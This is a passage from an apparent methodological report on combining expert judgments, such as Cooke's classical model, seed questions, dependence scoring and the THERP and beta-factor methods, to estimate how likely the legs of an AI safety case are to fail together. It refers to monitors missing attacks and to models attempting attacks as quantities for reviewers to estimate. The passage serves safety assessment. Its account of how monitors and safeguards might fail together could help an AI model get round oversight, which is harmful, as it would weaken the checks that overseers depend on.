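B gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence. If only A and B had taken part, A would have had 99.8% of the weight, even though her 90% ranges missed the true value four times out of ten. The weights depend on how the experts compare with one another, so one expert can get nearly all the weight even when the whole panel is weak.

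The model also has a cut-off, and experts whose calibration falls below it get no weight. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy, because an expert then maximizes her expected score over a long run of questions by stating what she believes. The theory doesn't specify the cut-off beyond requiring it to be above zero. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke credits the statistician Simon French with the idea of trying different cut-offs and keeping the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seeds. In the example, dropping B changes almost nothing, while a cut-off above 0.10 would leave only C with any weight. The volcanologist Willy Aspinall prefers a cut-off low enough for everyone to keep some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says that it has worked well in practice.

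The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If A gives a 10% chance that a rent index will exceed 240 and C gives 30%, weights of 20% and 80% give a combined chance of 26%. In the most used version of the model, each question has its own weights, so an expert gets more weight on questions where she gives a narrow range.

Averaging the experts' percentiles instead would be easier, but it can produce a distribution that none of them believes. If one expert's 90% range is 40 to 60 and another's is 80 to 100, averaging their percentiles gives a range of 60 to 80, which each expert considers at most 5% likely to contain the true value. Colson and Cooke report that Bamber and colleagues tried this on 33 studies and in 18 of them could reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the averaged distribution was well calibrated.

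### The track record

Delft has published the data from these studies, so other researchers can test the method. By 2006 the database held 45 studies, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seeds. Colson and Cooke added 33 more, conducted between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the British government, the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The data strongly support testing experts. Colson and Cooke (2018) found in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in the newer studies were statistically accurate. In a typical panel, the best expert's calibration score was 890,000 times the worst one's.

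Equal weights ignore the seeds and count every expert the same. On the seeds, performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of 3.4. But the analysts had used the same seeds to set the performance weights, and had chosen the cut-off to do well on them. A fairer test uses answers that were not used to set the weights.

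The best test would score the combined judgments on the questions the panel was convened to address, but analysts seldom learn the answers. Instead, they usually hold back some of the seeds, compute the weights from the rest, and score the combination on the ones held back. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) did this by removing one seed at a time, and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani later tried every possible split of the seeds.

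| Test | Studies | Seeds held back | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke (2008) | 13 | Half, then the other half | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | A fifth | 26 of 33 |

If the two kinds of weighting were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins out of 33 would be about one in a thousand.

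Cooke checked half of Clemen's numbers and found them correct, but argued that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails they have equal weight, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32. The analyst then scores that prediction on the removed tail. The same happens with each toss, and over all ten the combination looks about 90 times worse than it should.

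The argument is sound, and removing any seed question gives more weight to the experts who got it wrong. This bias against performance weights is weaker, but still present, when the analyst holds back two of ten seeds, as in many of Colson and Cooke's comparisons.

One feature of their test, however, favors performance weights. With only two seeds held back, calibration scores can't fall very far. An expert who misses both, one on each side, still scores about 0.03, whereas one who missed ten out of ten in the same way would score less than one in a billion. Information therefore counts for more in the product of calibration and information, and performance weights do better on information. On the held-back seeds, performance-weighted combinations had about 75% of the calibration score of equally weighted ones but were about twice as informative. Their product was therefore about 1.5 times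 as high, close to the typical advantage of 1.44 that Colson and Cooke report. Colson and Cooke reply that the loss of statistical power affects both kinds of weighting equally. That is true, but it still makes information count for more, which helps performance weights.

A safety decision-maker may not value narrow distributions that much. For a quantity such as the rate at which a monitor misses attacks, the decision depends on the upper tail, so a narrow distribution could be worse than a wide one that is slightly better calibrated.

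Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, rescored the older 45 studies with the log score, which depends on how much probability density the combined distribution placed on the true value. They compared the classical model with their own Bayesian method, which treats the experts' percentiles as data and needs no seeds. They estimated a 0.66 probability that their method has a higher average score than the classical model, and a 0.999 probability that it has a higher average score than equal weights. The 0.66 is weak evidence that their method is better than the classical model, and they tested the classical model by removing one seed at a time, which Cooke considers biased. Still, the results suggest that much of the advantage over equal weights may be available without seeds.

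*Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports a similar pattern for single best guesses. The median of a performance-weighted combination improved on the average of the experts' medians by 65%, and the median of an equally weighted combination improved on it by 46%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for whole distributions and averaging them, without performance weights.

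### Are some experts really better?

Equal weighting makes sense if the differences between experts' scores are only luck. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial*, tested this by randomly reassigning the real experts' answers to each seed question among imaginary experts. One imaginary expert might have the first person's answer to one question and the third person's answer to the next. If the real experts were equally skilled, the best and worst imaginary experts should score about the same as the best and worst real ones.

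They created 1,000 scrambled panels for each of 44 studies. By chance, a real panel would have a higher average calibration score than its scrambled versions about half the time. In 33 of the studies, the real panel scored higher than at least 80% of them. The best real experts also tended to be better calibrated than the best scrambled ones, and the worst real experts worse. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence was weaker in the 17 studies that asked for five percentiles. When all five were scored, the best real experts were not significantly better than the best scrambled ones. The tests covered only calibration.

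The result shows that an expert who does badly on some seeds tends to do badly on others in the same study, but it doesn't show why. Someone who was tired or in a hurry would give poor answers throughout the session, and scrambling would make that look like a lack of skill. The reason hardly matters for weighting her other answers from the same session, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to reuse her weight a year later.

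Even when experts really do differ, weights based on ten seeds may not help, because the seeds may not measure the differences well enough. In the study of surgical procedures in San Diego, the real panel beat 91% of its scrambled versions on average calibration, which suggests that the experts did differ. Yet on the held-back seeds, the performance-weighted combination scored less than half as much as the equally weighted one, the worst result in Colson and Cooke's collection.

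### Criticisms and replies

Scores based on only a few seeds can be noisy. Cooke calculated how often an expert he calls severely overconfident, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, would outscore a perfectly calibrated one. This happens 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten. A's counts in the worked example are exactly those expected from this overconfident expert. Dropping one of A's low misses raises her score from 0.10 to 0.27, while dropping a value from the bin below her median lowers it to 0.06.

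More seeds don't always make the weights stable. In a nuclear study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, eight experts answered 23 seeds, and two of them received all the weight, 77% and 23%. When Cooke removed the seeds one at a time, the leading expert's share ranged from 41% to 100%. Cooke responds that analysts routinely run and report this check, so readers can see how much the result depends on any one seed.

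Critics often complain that the model concentrates weight. Wilson and colleagues object that in many cases a single expert gets all of it, as happened with the Dutch investment managers. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted combination matched the best expert. They point out that the version with a single set of weights for all questions scored 1.83 times as high as the best expert alone in a typical study, at least on the seeds that set the weights. A panel reduced to one person may still forecast well, but it gives a safety regulator less protection against a gap in that person's knowledge, and the seeds will reveal the gap only if one of them covers it.

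Critics most often object that the seeds may not resemble the target questions. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke calls this a bald assumption and asks critics whether they would give equal weight on the target questions to two experts, one accurate and informative on the seeds and the other massively overconfident. Most people would not, which shows that seeds carry some information but not how much. A factor of a thousand between A and B is a strong claim about questions on which nobody has tested either of them. Holding back seeds can't settle the matter, because it only shows that performance on some seeds predicts performance on others. Cooke notes that in some studies the analysts eventually learned the answers to the target questions. In fields where that rarely happens, the choice of seeds rests on judgment. Wilson and colleagues add that suitable seeds are difficult to find and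 that answering them takes up the experts' time.

Wilson and colleagues also object that the model treats the experts' judgments as independent, although experts usually share evidence. Kallen and Cooke tested this on the early Delft studies by checking whether experts' medians tended to be too high, or too low, on the same questions. They rejected independence in about half the studies, mostly those with many seeds, where a test is most likely to detect dependence. In the nuclear dispersion study, the average correlation between two experts was 0.55. Averaging distributions doesn't narrow the result when more experts agree, so shared errors won't make the panel look more certain than its members. But under equal weights, eight experts who learned from the same source together get eight times the weight of one expert.

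Others dislike the combination of a p-value, an information measure and an optimised cut-off, which no single theory of probability justifies. Cooke replies that a bicycle obeys Newton's laws but does not follow from them. He regards combining expert judgments as an engineering problem, in which the designer sets an objective and tests whether the design meets it.

This objective is open to dispute. Cooke describes two forecasters who each give the probability of rain on 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The second forecaster gets the higher quadratic score, a standard measure added up over individual forecasts, by 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke takes this as a reason to reject such scores, because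 the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But anyone who noticed the pattern could use her forecasts to predict the rain perfectly. The classical model is designed for people who will take the panel's probabilities at face value, as a decision-maker reading a safety case usually would.

### What the scores cover

The model scores distributions for single quantities that the analyst can eventually measure. The experts in these studies sometimes judged discrete events, but Cooke says most of the quantities were effectively continuous. TU Delft's *Learn more*, a reading list for its course on the method, lists eliciting event probabilities and dependence as extra material.

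The conclusion of a leg has no percentiles, so it can't be sorted into bins. An analyst could instead collect many separate claims to which a reviewer gave the same probability and count how many were false, as with the rain forecasts. For small doubts, this takes a very large number of claims. Suppose she gives a 1% doubt to each of 100 independent claims, so the analyst expects about one to be false. If such claims are really false 2% of the time, there is still a 40% chance that at most one will be false.

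Wilson and colleagues treat one-off events separately for this reason. In their example, which uses simulated answers, ten experts judge whether a pump will fail in a flash flood. Eight who reason alike give probabilities between 0.33 and 0.49, and two who reason differently give about 0.1. Weighting all ten equally gives 0.35. Their Bayesian method, which allows for the similarity within each group, gives 0.30. It uses no seeds, so the result depends on the experts' reasons but not on their past accuracy.

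The scores also don't reflect experts' beliefs about dependence. Suppose two reviewers give identical percentiles for the share of attacks that a monitor misses and for the share of sessions in which the model attempts an attack. The reviewers will get the same calibration score, information score and weight, whatever the true values are. But one may believe the two rates are independent, which gives a 0.25% chance that both exceed their 95th percentiles, while the other believes they rise and fall together, which gives 5%. To find out which reviewer is right, the analyst would need seed questions about the dependence itself.

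## Can experts be tested on dependence itself?

To test reviewers on dependence, an analyst needs pairs of quantities whose joint behaviour can be computed, as well as a rule for scoring the answers. Werner and colleagues credit Morales-Nápoles and Worm with the first such rule, from 2013, and knew of no other when they published their review.

### Scoring a correlation

An expert's answers about dependence imply a joint distribution, and the analyst can measure how much it overlaps with the true one. For two densities f and g, the overlap η is the integral of √(f × g). It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no outcome is possible under both. The Hellinger distance is √(1 − η), and the dependence calibration score is one minus that distance. The comparison uses only the copulas, so errors about each quantity on its own don't affect the score.

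If both copulas are normal, the overlap depends only on the two correlation matrices. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, give it as

η = det(Σ₁)^¼ × det(Σ₂)^¼ / det(½Σ₁ + ½Σ₂)^½

where det is the determinant, a single number computed from a matrix. For two quantities with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r². If the true correlation is r and the expert's answer is s, the formula becomes

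η = ((1 − r²)(1 − s²))^¼ / √(1 − ((r + s)/2)²)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the expert says 0.2. The numerator is 0.885 and the denominator is 0.917, so the overlap is 0.966, the distance is 0.18 and the score is 0.82. An expert who says 0.9 gets an overlap of 0.893 and a score of 0.67. Her answer is closer to the true correlation but scores lower, because a correlation of 0.9 implies much more accurate prediction. Learning one quantity leaves 80% of the spread in the other at a correlation of 0.6, compared with 98% at 0.2 and 44% at 0.9.

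| Answer when the true correlation is 0.6 | Score | Score if the analyst averages the determinants |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The last column uses the formula printed in the review by Werner and colleagues, which averages the two determinants, whereas the original formula averages the two matrices. The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint, since it gives a perfect score to an expert who gets the sign of the correlation wrong. Morales Nápoles, in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, shows why comparing determinants can't measure an expert's accuracy. In his example, the true correlations among three quantities are 0.91, 0.52 and 0.80, but an expert who answers −0.91, −0.91 and 0.73 produces a matrix with the same determinant.

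Even the correct formula works poorly for safety cases. An expert who says the two quantities are unrelated still scores 0.75, more than one who says 0.9. For two yes-or-no claims, the analyst can compute the overlap by adding up √(p × q) over the four possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of the outcome and q the reviewer's. Suppose two legs have a doubt of 0.01 each and a true joint doubt of 0.0031. A reviewer who assumes independence gives 0.0001, about 30 times too low, yet scores 0.96 because the outcomes she misjudges are rare and hardly affect the overlap. An analyst testing safety reviewers would do better to score the factor by which a stated joint probability differs from the true one.

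### Fourteen people and the air in Alabama

Morales-Nápoles and colleagues ran a pilot study at TU Delft in December 2011. The 14 experts were nine graduate students with formal training in statistics and five researchers from the university and TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The subject was air pollution in Alabama, specifically how monthly sulphur dioxide emissions from five groups of power stations relate to fine particles at one monitoring site. The team used two models, one based on the real data and another in which they changed the sizes of the correlations and made one of them negative.

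Participants estimated seven correlations for each model, some of them conditional on others. Half the participants answered conditional questions about the real model and ratio questions about the altered one, and the other half did the reverse. For example, one conditional question was how often particle levels were above their median in months when one group's emissions were above their own median. Later questions added more groups, up to five at once. All the columns of numbers in the table except the first give dependence calibration scores. The last column gives the score of an imaginary participant who calls every pair unrelated.

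| Model and format | Average error per correlation | Average expert | Best expert | Equal weights | Weighted by score | "All unrelated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, ratios | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Real, conditional | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Altered, ratios | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Altered, conditional | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

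The average expert scored below the imaginary participant in all four settings, though only barely in the last. Seven of the 14 experts beat that participant on the real model, but only three clearly did on the altered model. This is partly because the score penalizes overstated correlations heavily. Still, most individuals would have done as well or better by ignoring dependence, whereas the plain average of seven people's matrices always scored better than ignoring it would have.

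The best expert's matrix for the real data was close enough to the truth that, at the 5% level, it could have come from a sample of 300 observations. The organisers had sent everyone the data sets a week earlier, so participants could have worked out the answers by analysing the files, but the average error of 0.4 suggests that few did.

Skill at estimating single quantities did not carry over to dependence. Ten of each participant's 20 questions also served as seed questions for the classical model, which gave one expert 93% of the weight in the first group. That expert came fifth and sixth out of seven on dependence. In the second group, the classical model gave all the weight to an expert who came sixth on one model and last on the other. The person with the best dependence estimates for the real data had the second-worst calibration score of the seven. An analyst who used classical weights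 to combine the experts' dependence estimates would have relied on some of the worst judges of dependence.

Skill at judging dependence seemed to persist from one model to the other. The rank correlation between the experts' scores on the two models was 0.43 in the first group and 0.83 in the second. This is encouraging for the use of seeds, because the two models differed in both their correlations and the question format. But with only seven people in each group, the 0.43 could easily be due to chance, and everyone judged both models in the same half-day workshop.

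The weighted combination beat the best single expert in two settings and matched that expert in the other two, where it gave them all the weight. This is a favourable test, because the researchers set the weights and the cut-off using the same correlations they then used to score the result. The dependence score also separates experts only slightly, unlike the classical score. Two experts who score 0.82 and 0.67 would get 55% and 45% of the weight. Most of the improvement comes from dropping the answers of experts who score below the cut-off.

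Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats when they scored whole matrices. They could not tell whether ratios had low errors on the real data because of the format or because the model made more physical sense. They also told participants that the normal copula applied, which nobody could tell a safety reviewer.

In a study of rainfall, experts judged how likely heavy rain was to last a long time, and the researchers compared the resulting copula with a Gumbel copula fitted to measurements. This made the test sensitive to tail dependence, which the Gumbel copula has and the normal one lacks. Morales Napoles, Paprotny and colleagues (2017), in *Characterization of Precipitation through Copulas and Expert Judgement for Risk Assessment*, found that the Gumbel fitted best of three copula families at all 33 Dutch weather stations. Werner and colleagues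 report that the score-weighted combination outperformed the individual experts, and that the best judges of single quantities were again not the best judges of dependence. Their summary doesn't include the panel size, so the study supports the direction of the Alabama result but doesn't show how strong it is.

### More people or more questions

An analyst with a limited budget can ask more people the same question or ask the same people in several formats. Adding people helps much more, as *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reported, though both options have diminishing returns. One person's answers all draw on the same knowledge, whatever the format. If a reviewer doesn't know that one contractor wrote both sets of tests, asking the reviewer again in another format won't reveal it, but asking a colleague might.

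Averaging also made the results less variable, which reduces the risk of a very bad estimate. The largest gains came from averaging only the judgments of people who did well individually. An analyst needs seed questions to identify those people, and has to hold some back to check that the chosen group wasn't just lucky.

### Averaging away an agreement

Averaging two reviewers' probability distributions can make the inability leg and the safeguards leg dependent, even if both reviewers judge them independent. Suppose one reviewer has a doubt of 0.01 in each leg and the other has a doubt of 0.2 in each. Their joint doubts are 0.0001 and 0.04, which average 0.020. The average doubt in each leg is 0.105, and multiplying those gives only 0.011. In the averaged distribution, learning that one leg is false raises the doubt in the other from 10.5% to 19%.

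A decision-maker who doesn't know which reviewer to believe should take the failure of one leg as evidence that the pessimistic reviewer is right, and should then worry more about the other leg. The legs are dependent for her because she is uncertain about the reviewers. Werner and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bradley, Dietrich and List, who question whether a combined judgment must preserve independence that the experts agree on, unless that independence follows from the structure of the problem. For alternative legs, an analyst who averages the reviewers' doubts about each leg and then multiplies the averages will report about half the joint doubt that the reviewers' own figures support.

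More subtly, averaging correlation matrices can introduce a direct connection that every reviewer rejected. Suppose two reviewers agree that the model's hacking skill affects how often it attempts attacks only through its success at evading the monitor. One gives correlations of 0.9 for each link in that chain, which implies 0.81 between skill and attempts. The other gives 0.1 for each link, which implies 0.01. The averages are 0.5 for each link and 0.41 between skill and attempts. A chain with links of 0.5 would imply only 0.25, so the averaged matrix contains a direct connection between skill and attempts.

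If the reviewers have agreed on a diagram, the analyst can keep it by averaging their inputs, such as the probability of the shared cause and the chance that each leg is false given that cause. Averaging removes the dependence that comes from not knowing which reviewer is right, so the analyst should then add a node for this, with arrows to every input they disagree on. The diagram then shows how much of the joint doubt comes from a shared flaw in the safety case and how much from disagreement between the reviewers.

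### Experts who make the same mistakes

If n people's errors are equally large and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem in general and showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

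Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured the correlation between experts' errors in 40 panels with 698 experts. For each expert and seed question, he found the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell, which shows whether the expert guessed too high or too low. Across questions, the average correlation between the percentiles of two experts in a panel was 0.39. If errors in best guesses are equally correlated, five experts are equivalent to about two independent ones, ten are equivalent to 2.2, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6.

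Cooke also found that averaging experts' best guesses was hardly better than picking an expert at random, and that the guesses' percentage errors had such extreme outliers that the average error did not stabilize as more forecasts were added. He recommends looking for better experts rather than more of them. In panels that were accurate on the whole, experts whose 90% ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be the accurate ones. In inaccurate panels, those who differed from their colleagues tended to be more accurate. An analyst can't tell which kind of panel it is without testing it, so agreement alone is no guide to accuracy.

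*Why Are Experts Correlated?* attributes correlations between judges largely to correlations among the cues they use. To make AI reviewers' errors less alike, an analyst could give one reviewer the raw transcripts and let another run new tests.

An analyst could try to measure the correlation between experts and correct for it. Jouini and Clemen's method does this by joining the experts' distributions with a copula, and Kallen and Cooke tested it on two panels.

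| Panel | Average correlation between experts | Calibration, copula method | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of radioactive material | 0.55 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Dutch office rents | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The copula method multiplies the experts' densities together, so its combined distributions are narrow, and these distributions missed the true values too often. Kallen and Cooke suggest that a more flexible copula might do better, since theirs assumes that every pair of experts is equally dependent. But a more flexible copula would require estimating more correlations from the same few seeds. Huang, Broomell and Golman's *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* cites work by Winkler and Clemen on two forecasters, in which small errors in the estimated correlation made the best weights fluctuate wildly, sometimes outside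 the range from zero to one. With five safety reviewers and a dozen seeds, the data may support nothing more complex than dropping the worst performers and weighting the rest equally.

All these correlations concern single quantities. Reviewers' errors about dependence itself could be more closely correlated, because the field has only a few well-known accounts of how a model might defeat several safeguards at once, and most reviewers have read the same few.

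### Seeds for reviewers of AI systems

A seed question on dependence needs an answer that the analyst can compute and the reviewer can't look up. The question should also be as close as possible to the target, which is the reviewer's doubt about two claims concerning one model.

Benchmark results are the easiest to obtain. An analyst could take 30 models that have scores on both a hacking test and a biology test, and ask how many of the 15 best at hacking are also among the 15 best at biology. The answer is exact for those 30 models but less informative about models in general. If the correlation among the 30 is 0.6, a 95% interval for the wider population runs from about 0.31 to 0.79. General capability is a more serious problem. If each score correlates at 0.9 with overall capability, the two scores will correlate at about 0.81 even if nothing else connects them. A reviewer who knows only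 that better models are better at most things will do well on such seeds, but that knowledge won't help her judge the remaining doubts about one model. Comparing models of similar overall capability would remove much of this effect but leave few models to compare.

Errors that language models share have the right format for such a test, since they are yes-or-no events and often rare. Nogueira and colleagues, for example, found that a majority vote among five implementations brought less than half the expected gain in reliability. Suppose each of five programs fails on 10% of problems. A majority would fail on 0.9% if the failures were independent, but on 5.4% with only half the expected gain.

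An analyst could tell a reviewer that two models each fail on 10% of a set of problems and ask for the share on which both fail. The set needs to be large because small counts of shared failures vary a lot by chance. On the 224 problems that Nogueira and colleagues used, the two models would share about two failures on average if they failed independently and about eight if phi were 0.3. Thousands of problems would give a reliable answer. Twelve models form 66 pairs, but these provide far fewer than 66 independent tests because each model appears in 11 pairs.

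A closer version of the test would use two monitors that have both examined the same recorded attacks. If a reviewer can't estimate how often both monitors miss an attack when each misses 5%, we have little reason to trust her estimate of whether the monitor and the sandbox would fail together. If she can, we learn less about whether to trust her, because her estimate for the monitor and the sandbox also depends on whether the whole set of attacks was too weak.

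Past evaluation findings come closest in subject to safety arguments. An analyst could collect pairs of published claims about the same model, such as "it can't complete this kind of intrusion" and "this monitor catches such attempts", and check how often later work overturned both. Suppose there were 100 such pairs, each claim had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance that both claims in a pair were wrong was 3.7%. The analyst would then find three or more pairs with both claims overturned 72% of the time, compared with 8% if the claims were independent. So even 100 pairs, far more than an analyst is likely to find, would only roughly distinguish strong dependence from none, and would be almost no help in comparing one reviewer with another.

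The record is also biased. A finding that nobody has overturned may be one that nobody has checked. An investigator who finds one mistake in a report has reason to look for others, so double reversals will be more common in the record than double errors actually are. Reviewers who worked on the original evaluations may also remember the outcome.

A fourth kind of seed uses the current evaluation. Before the tests run, the reviewer gives her median for dozens of results, such as the model's score on each hacking task and the share of attacks that get past each monitor. For pairs of these results, she also gives the probability that both will be above her medians or both below. Statisticians call this the quadrant probability, and Werner and colleagues think it deserves more attention in elicitation. The quadrant probability is 50% for unrelated quantities and doesn't require a population to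 draw from.

Afterwards the analyst counts the pairs that landed on the same side. If the reviewer gave 70% for each of 40 pairs, about 28 should. With independence the expected number is 20, and 28 or more would happen less than 1% of the time. This tests whether surprises about one part of the evidence tend to come with surprises about another, given everything the reviewer already knew, which is what matters for the safety case. The developer is going to run the tests anyway, so the seed questions take only the reviewer's time.

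If the model turns out to be much more capable than a reviewer expected, most of her pairs will land above both medians, so 40 pairs from one model may carry little more information than a handful. The analyst would have to spread the pairs over several models, which takes months. A reviewer whose medians are always too low will also seem to have found dependence when she has only made the same error each time, so the analyst has to check her medians separately.

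The method also tests the middle of her distributions, whereas the legs of a safety case usually fail in the tails. If two results are independent, both values exceed her 95th percentiles in one pair out of 400. Even if the second value had a 30% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile whenever the first did, both would do so in only 1.5% of pairs, or less than once in 40. A reviewer who understands the middle but badly misjudges the tail would pass.

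These seed questions can identify reviewers who confuse conditional probabilities, ignore common causes or assume them everywhere, and the analyst can then exclude their answers. But the results don't justify giving one of the remaining reviewers ten times the weight of another on a question about a double failure that no reviewer has ever seen.

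## How have safety assessors put dependence into numbers before?

Nuclear and industrial safety assessors faced this problem decades ago. Two operators can make the same mistake, and two valves can jam for the same reason, but such double failures happen too rarely to estimate dependence by counting them. Assessors therefore wrote rules that turn a description of the situation into a number, or built models that compute the number from an expert's beliefs. Regulators have accepted many of the results, though an outsider can check some parts much better than others.

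### Human errors: five levels of dependence

In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), estimates how likely plant staff are to make mistakes. An analyst breaks a job into tasks and gives each one an error probability as if it were independent of the others. For every task after the first, the analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence on the previous task, based on how close the tasks are in time and place, how their functions relate, how much stress the staff are under and how similar the people are.

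Each level has a number K. If task A has gone wrong, the probability that task B goes wrong too is

P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

| Level | K | P(B given A) if P(B) is 0.01 | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
| Low | 19 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| Zero | infinity | 0.01 | 0 |

Suppose a technician has a 0.01 chance of leaving a valve closed after a test, and a colleague who checks the valves has a 0.1 chance of missing a closed one. If the two errors were independent, the valve would stay closed with probability 0.001. But they work the same shift and the colleague trusts the technician, so the analyst chooses moderate dependence. The colleague's chance of missing the valve rises to 1.6/7, or 0.23, and the probability that it stays closed rises to 0.0023.

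The formula moves P(B) a fixed fraction of the way to 1, which is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. If the two errors are equally likely, this fraction equals the phi coefficient. Low dependence then gives a phi of only 0.05, but it makes an error of probability 0.01 about six times as likely, and one of probability 0.0001 about 500 times as likely.

An auditor can check the arithmetic and see which level the analyst chose. SPAR-H, a later method for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes that choice easier to check. The analyst answers four questions about whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they are in the same place, and whether the crew gets new cues in between. If the same crew acts in the same place at nearly the same time, the analyst assigns complete dependence. If a different crew works later, the analyst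 still assigns low dependence. Two analysts with the same plant records should reach the same level.

The auditor can't check the conversion from level to number in either method. Swain and Guttmann set the fractions by judgment, for situations where nobody had measured the conditional probability. The Commission's 2005 guidance on good practice suggests that analysts keep the combined probability of several errors in one accident sequence above roughly 1 in 100,000, because unmodeled events, such as a heart attack, are hard to rule out.

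A reviewer of an AI safety case could borrow the five levels, but she would have to be careful about which leg she starts from. In THERP, P(B) describes a task in isolation, whereas her doubt about a leg already includes causes it shares with other legs. Suppose her doubts are 0.1 for the safeguards leg and 0.01 for the inability leg, and she chooses high dependence. If she starts from the safeguards leg, the formula gives the inability leg a 50.5% chance of being false as well. Her joint doubt is then 0.0505, five times her doubt about the inability leg alone. This violates the Fréchet bounds, under which the joint doubt cannot exceed the smaller of the two doubts. Starting from the inability leg gives 0.01 × 0.55, or 0.0055, which is possible.

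### Hardware: scoring a beta factor from a checklist

Engineers who design redundant equipment use a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. Karl Fleming introduced it in the 1970s for reactor safety studies. If each of two channels fails with probability p, both fail with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

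Counting shared failures for a new design would take too long, so engineers score the design instead. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety electronics, has a checklist for this in an annex to Part 6. An assessor answers questions about how separate and diverse the channels are, how staff are trained and how the environment is controlled. For example, she might record whether the channels' cables run apart, or whether different people maintain each channel at different times. Each favourable answer earns points, and the total determines beta. The last column of the table assumes two logic units that each fail with probability 0.01, so both would fail with probability 0.0001 if they were independent.

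| Score | Beta for logic units | Beta for sensors and valves | Probability that both logic units fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% | 0.00015 |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% | 0.00020 |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% | 0.00030 |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% | 0.00059 |

The worst beta that the hardware engineers' checklist gives for a logic unit, 5%, is almost exactly what THERP gives for low dependence, the lowest level above zero on its scale for human reliability. THERP's moderate level, 14%, is higher than any beta the checklist can produce.

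The Unified Partial Method, which British nuclear engineers developed, works in a similar way. An assessor grades a system in eight categories, including separation, safety culture and how well engineers understand the design. Each grade has a score, and beta is the total divided by 50,000. Beta ranges from about 0.001 with the best grade in every category to about 0.3 with the worst. Adding the scores ignores interactions between categories, so better training lowers beta by the same amount whether the channels share a room or stand in separate buildings. Zitrou, Bedford and Walls later recast the method as an influence diagram, a relative of the Bayesian network, to represent these interactions.

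An outsider can audit the answers well by walking through the plant, looking at the cables and reading the maintenance rota. She can also see how close a score is to a boundary, which matters because raising a logic unit's score from 69 to 71 halves its beta.

The weights are harder to defend, since the IEC annex itself attributes its points to engineering judgment. Nuclear operators pool reports of common-cause failures and the oil industry keeps maintenance records, so there is evidence on real beta factors. In 2015, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF analysed maintenance records from oil and gas facilities and estimated beta factors above 10% for several types of equipment, more than the checklist's maximum for a pair of sensors or valves. The checklist is probably better for ranking designs than for estimating their beta factors.

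Developers of AI systems have no comparable records for safety arguments, so they could not find out if a checklist's numbers were too low. Hardware beta factors would be a poor substitute because they describe how often similar components fail together, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether two different arguments about one model are both wrong. If the doubt in each of two legs is 0.1, a beta of 5% gives a joint doubt of 0.014, barely above the 0.01 they would have if independent. Data on valves and relays give no reason to think that arguments share so few flaws.

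### A Bayesian network for nuclear software

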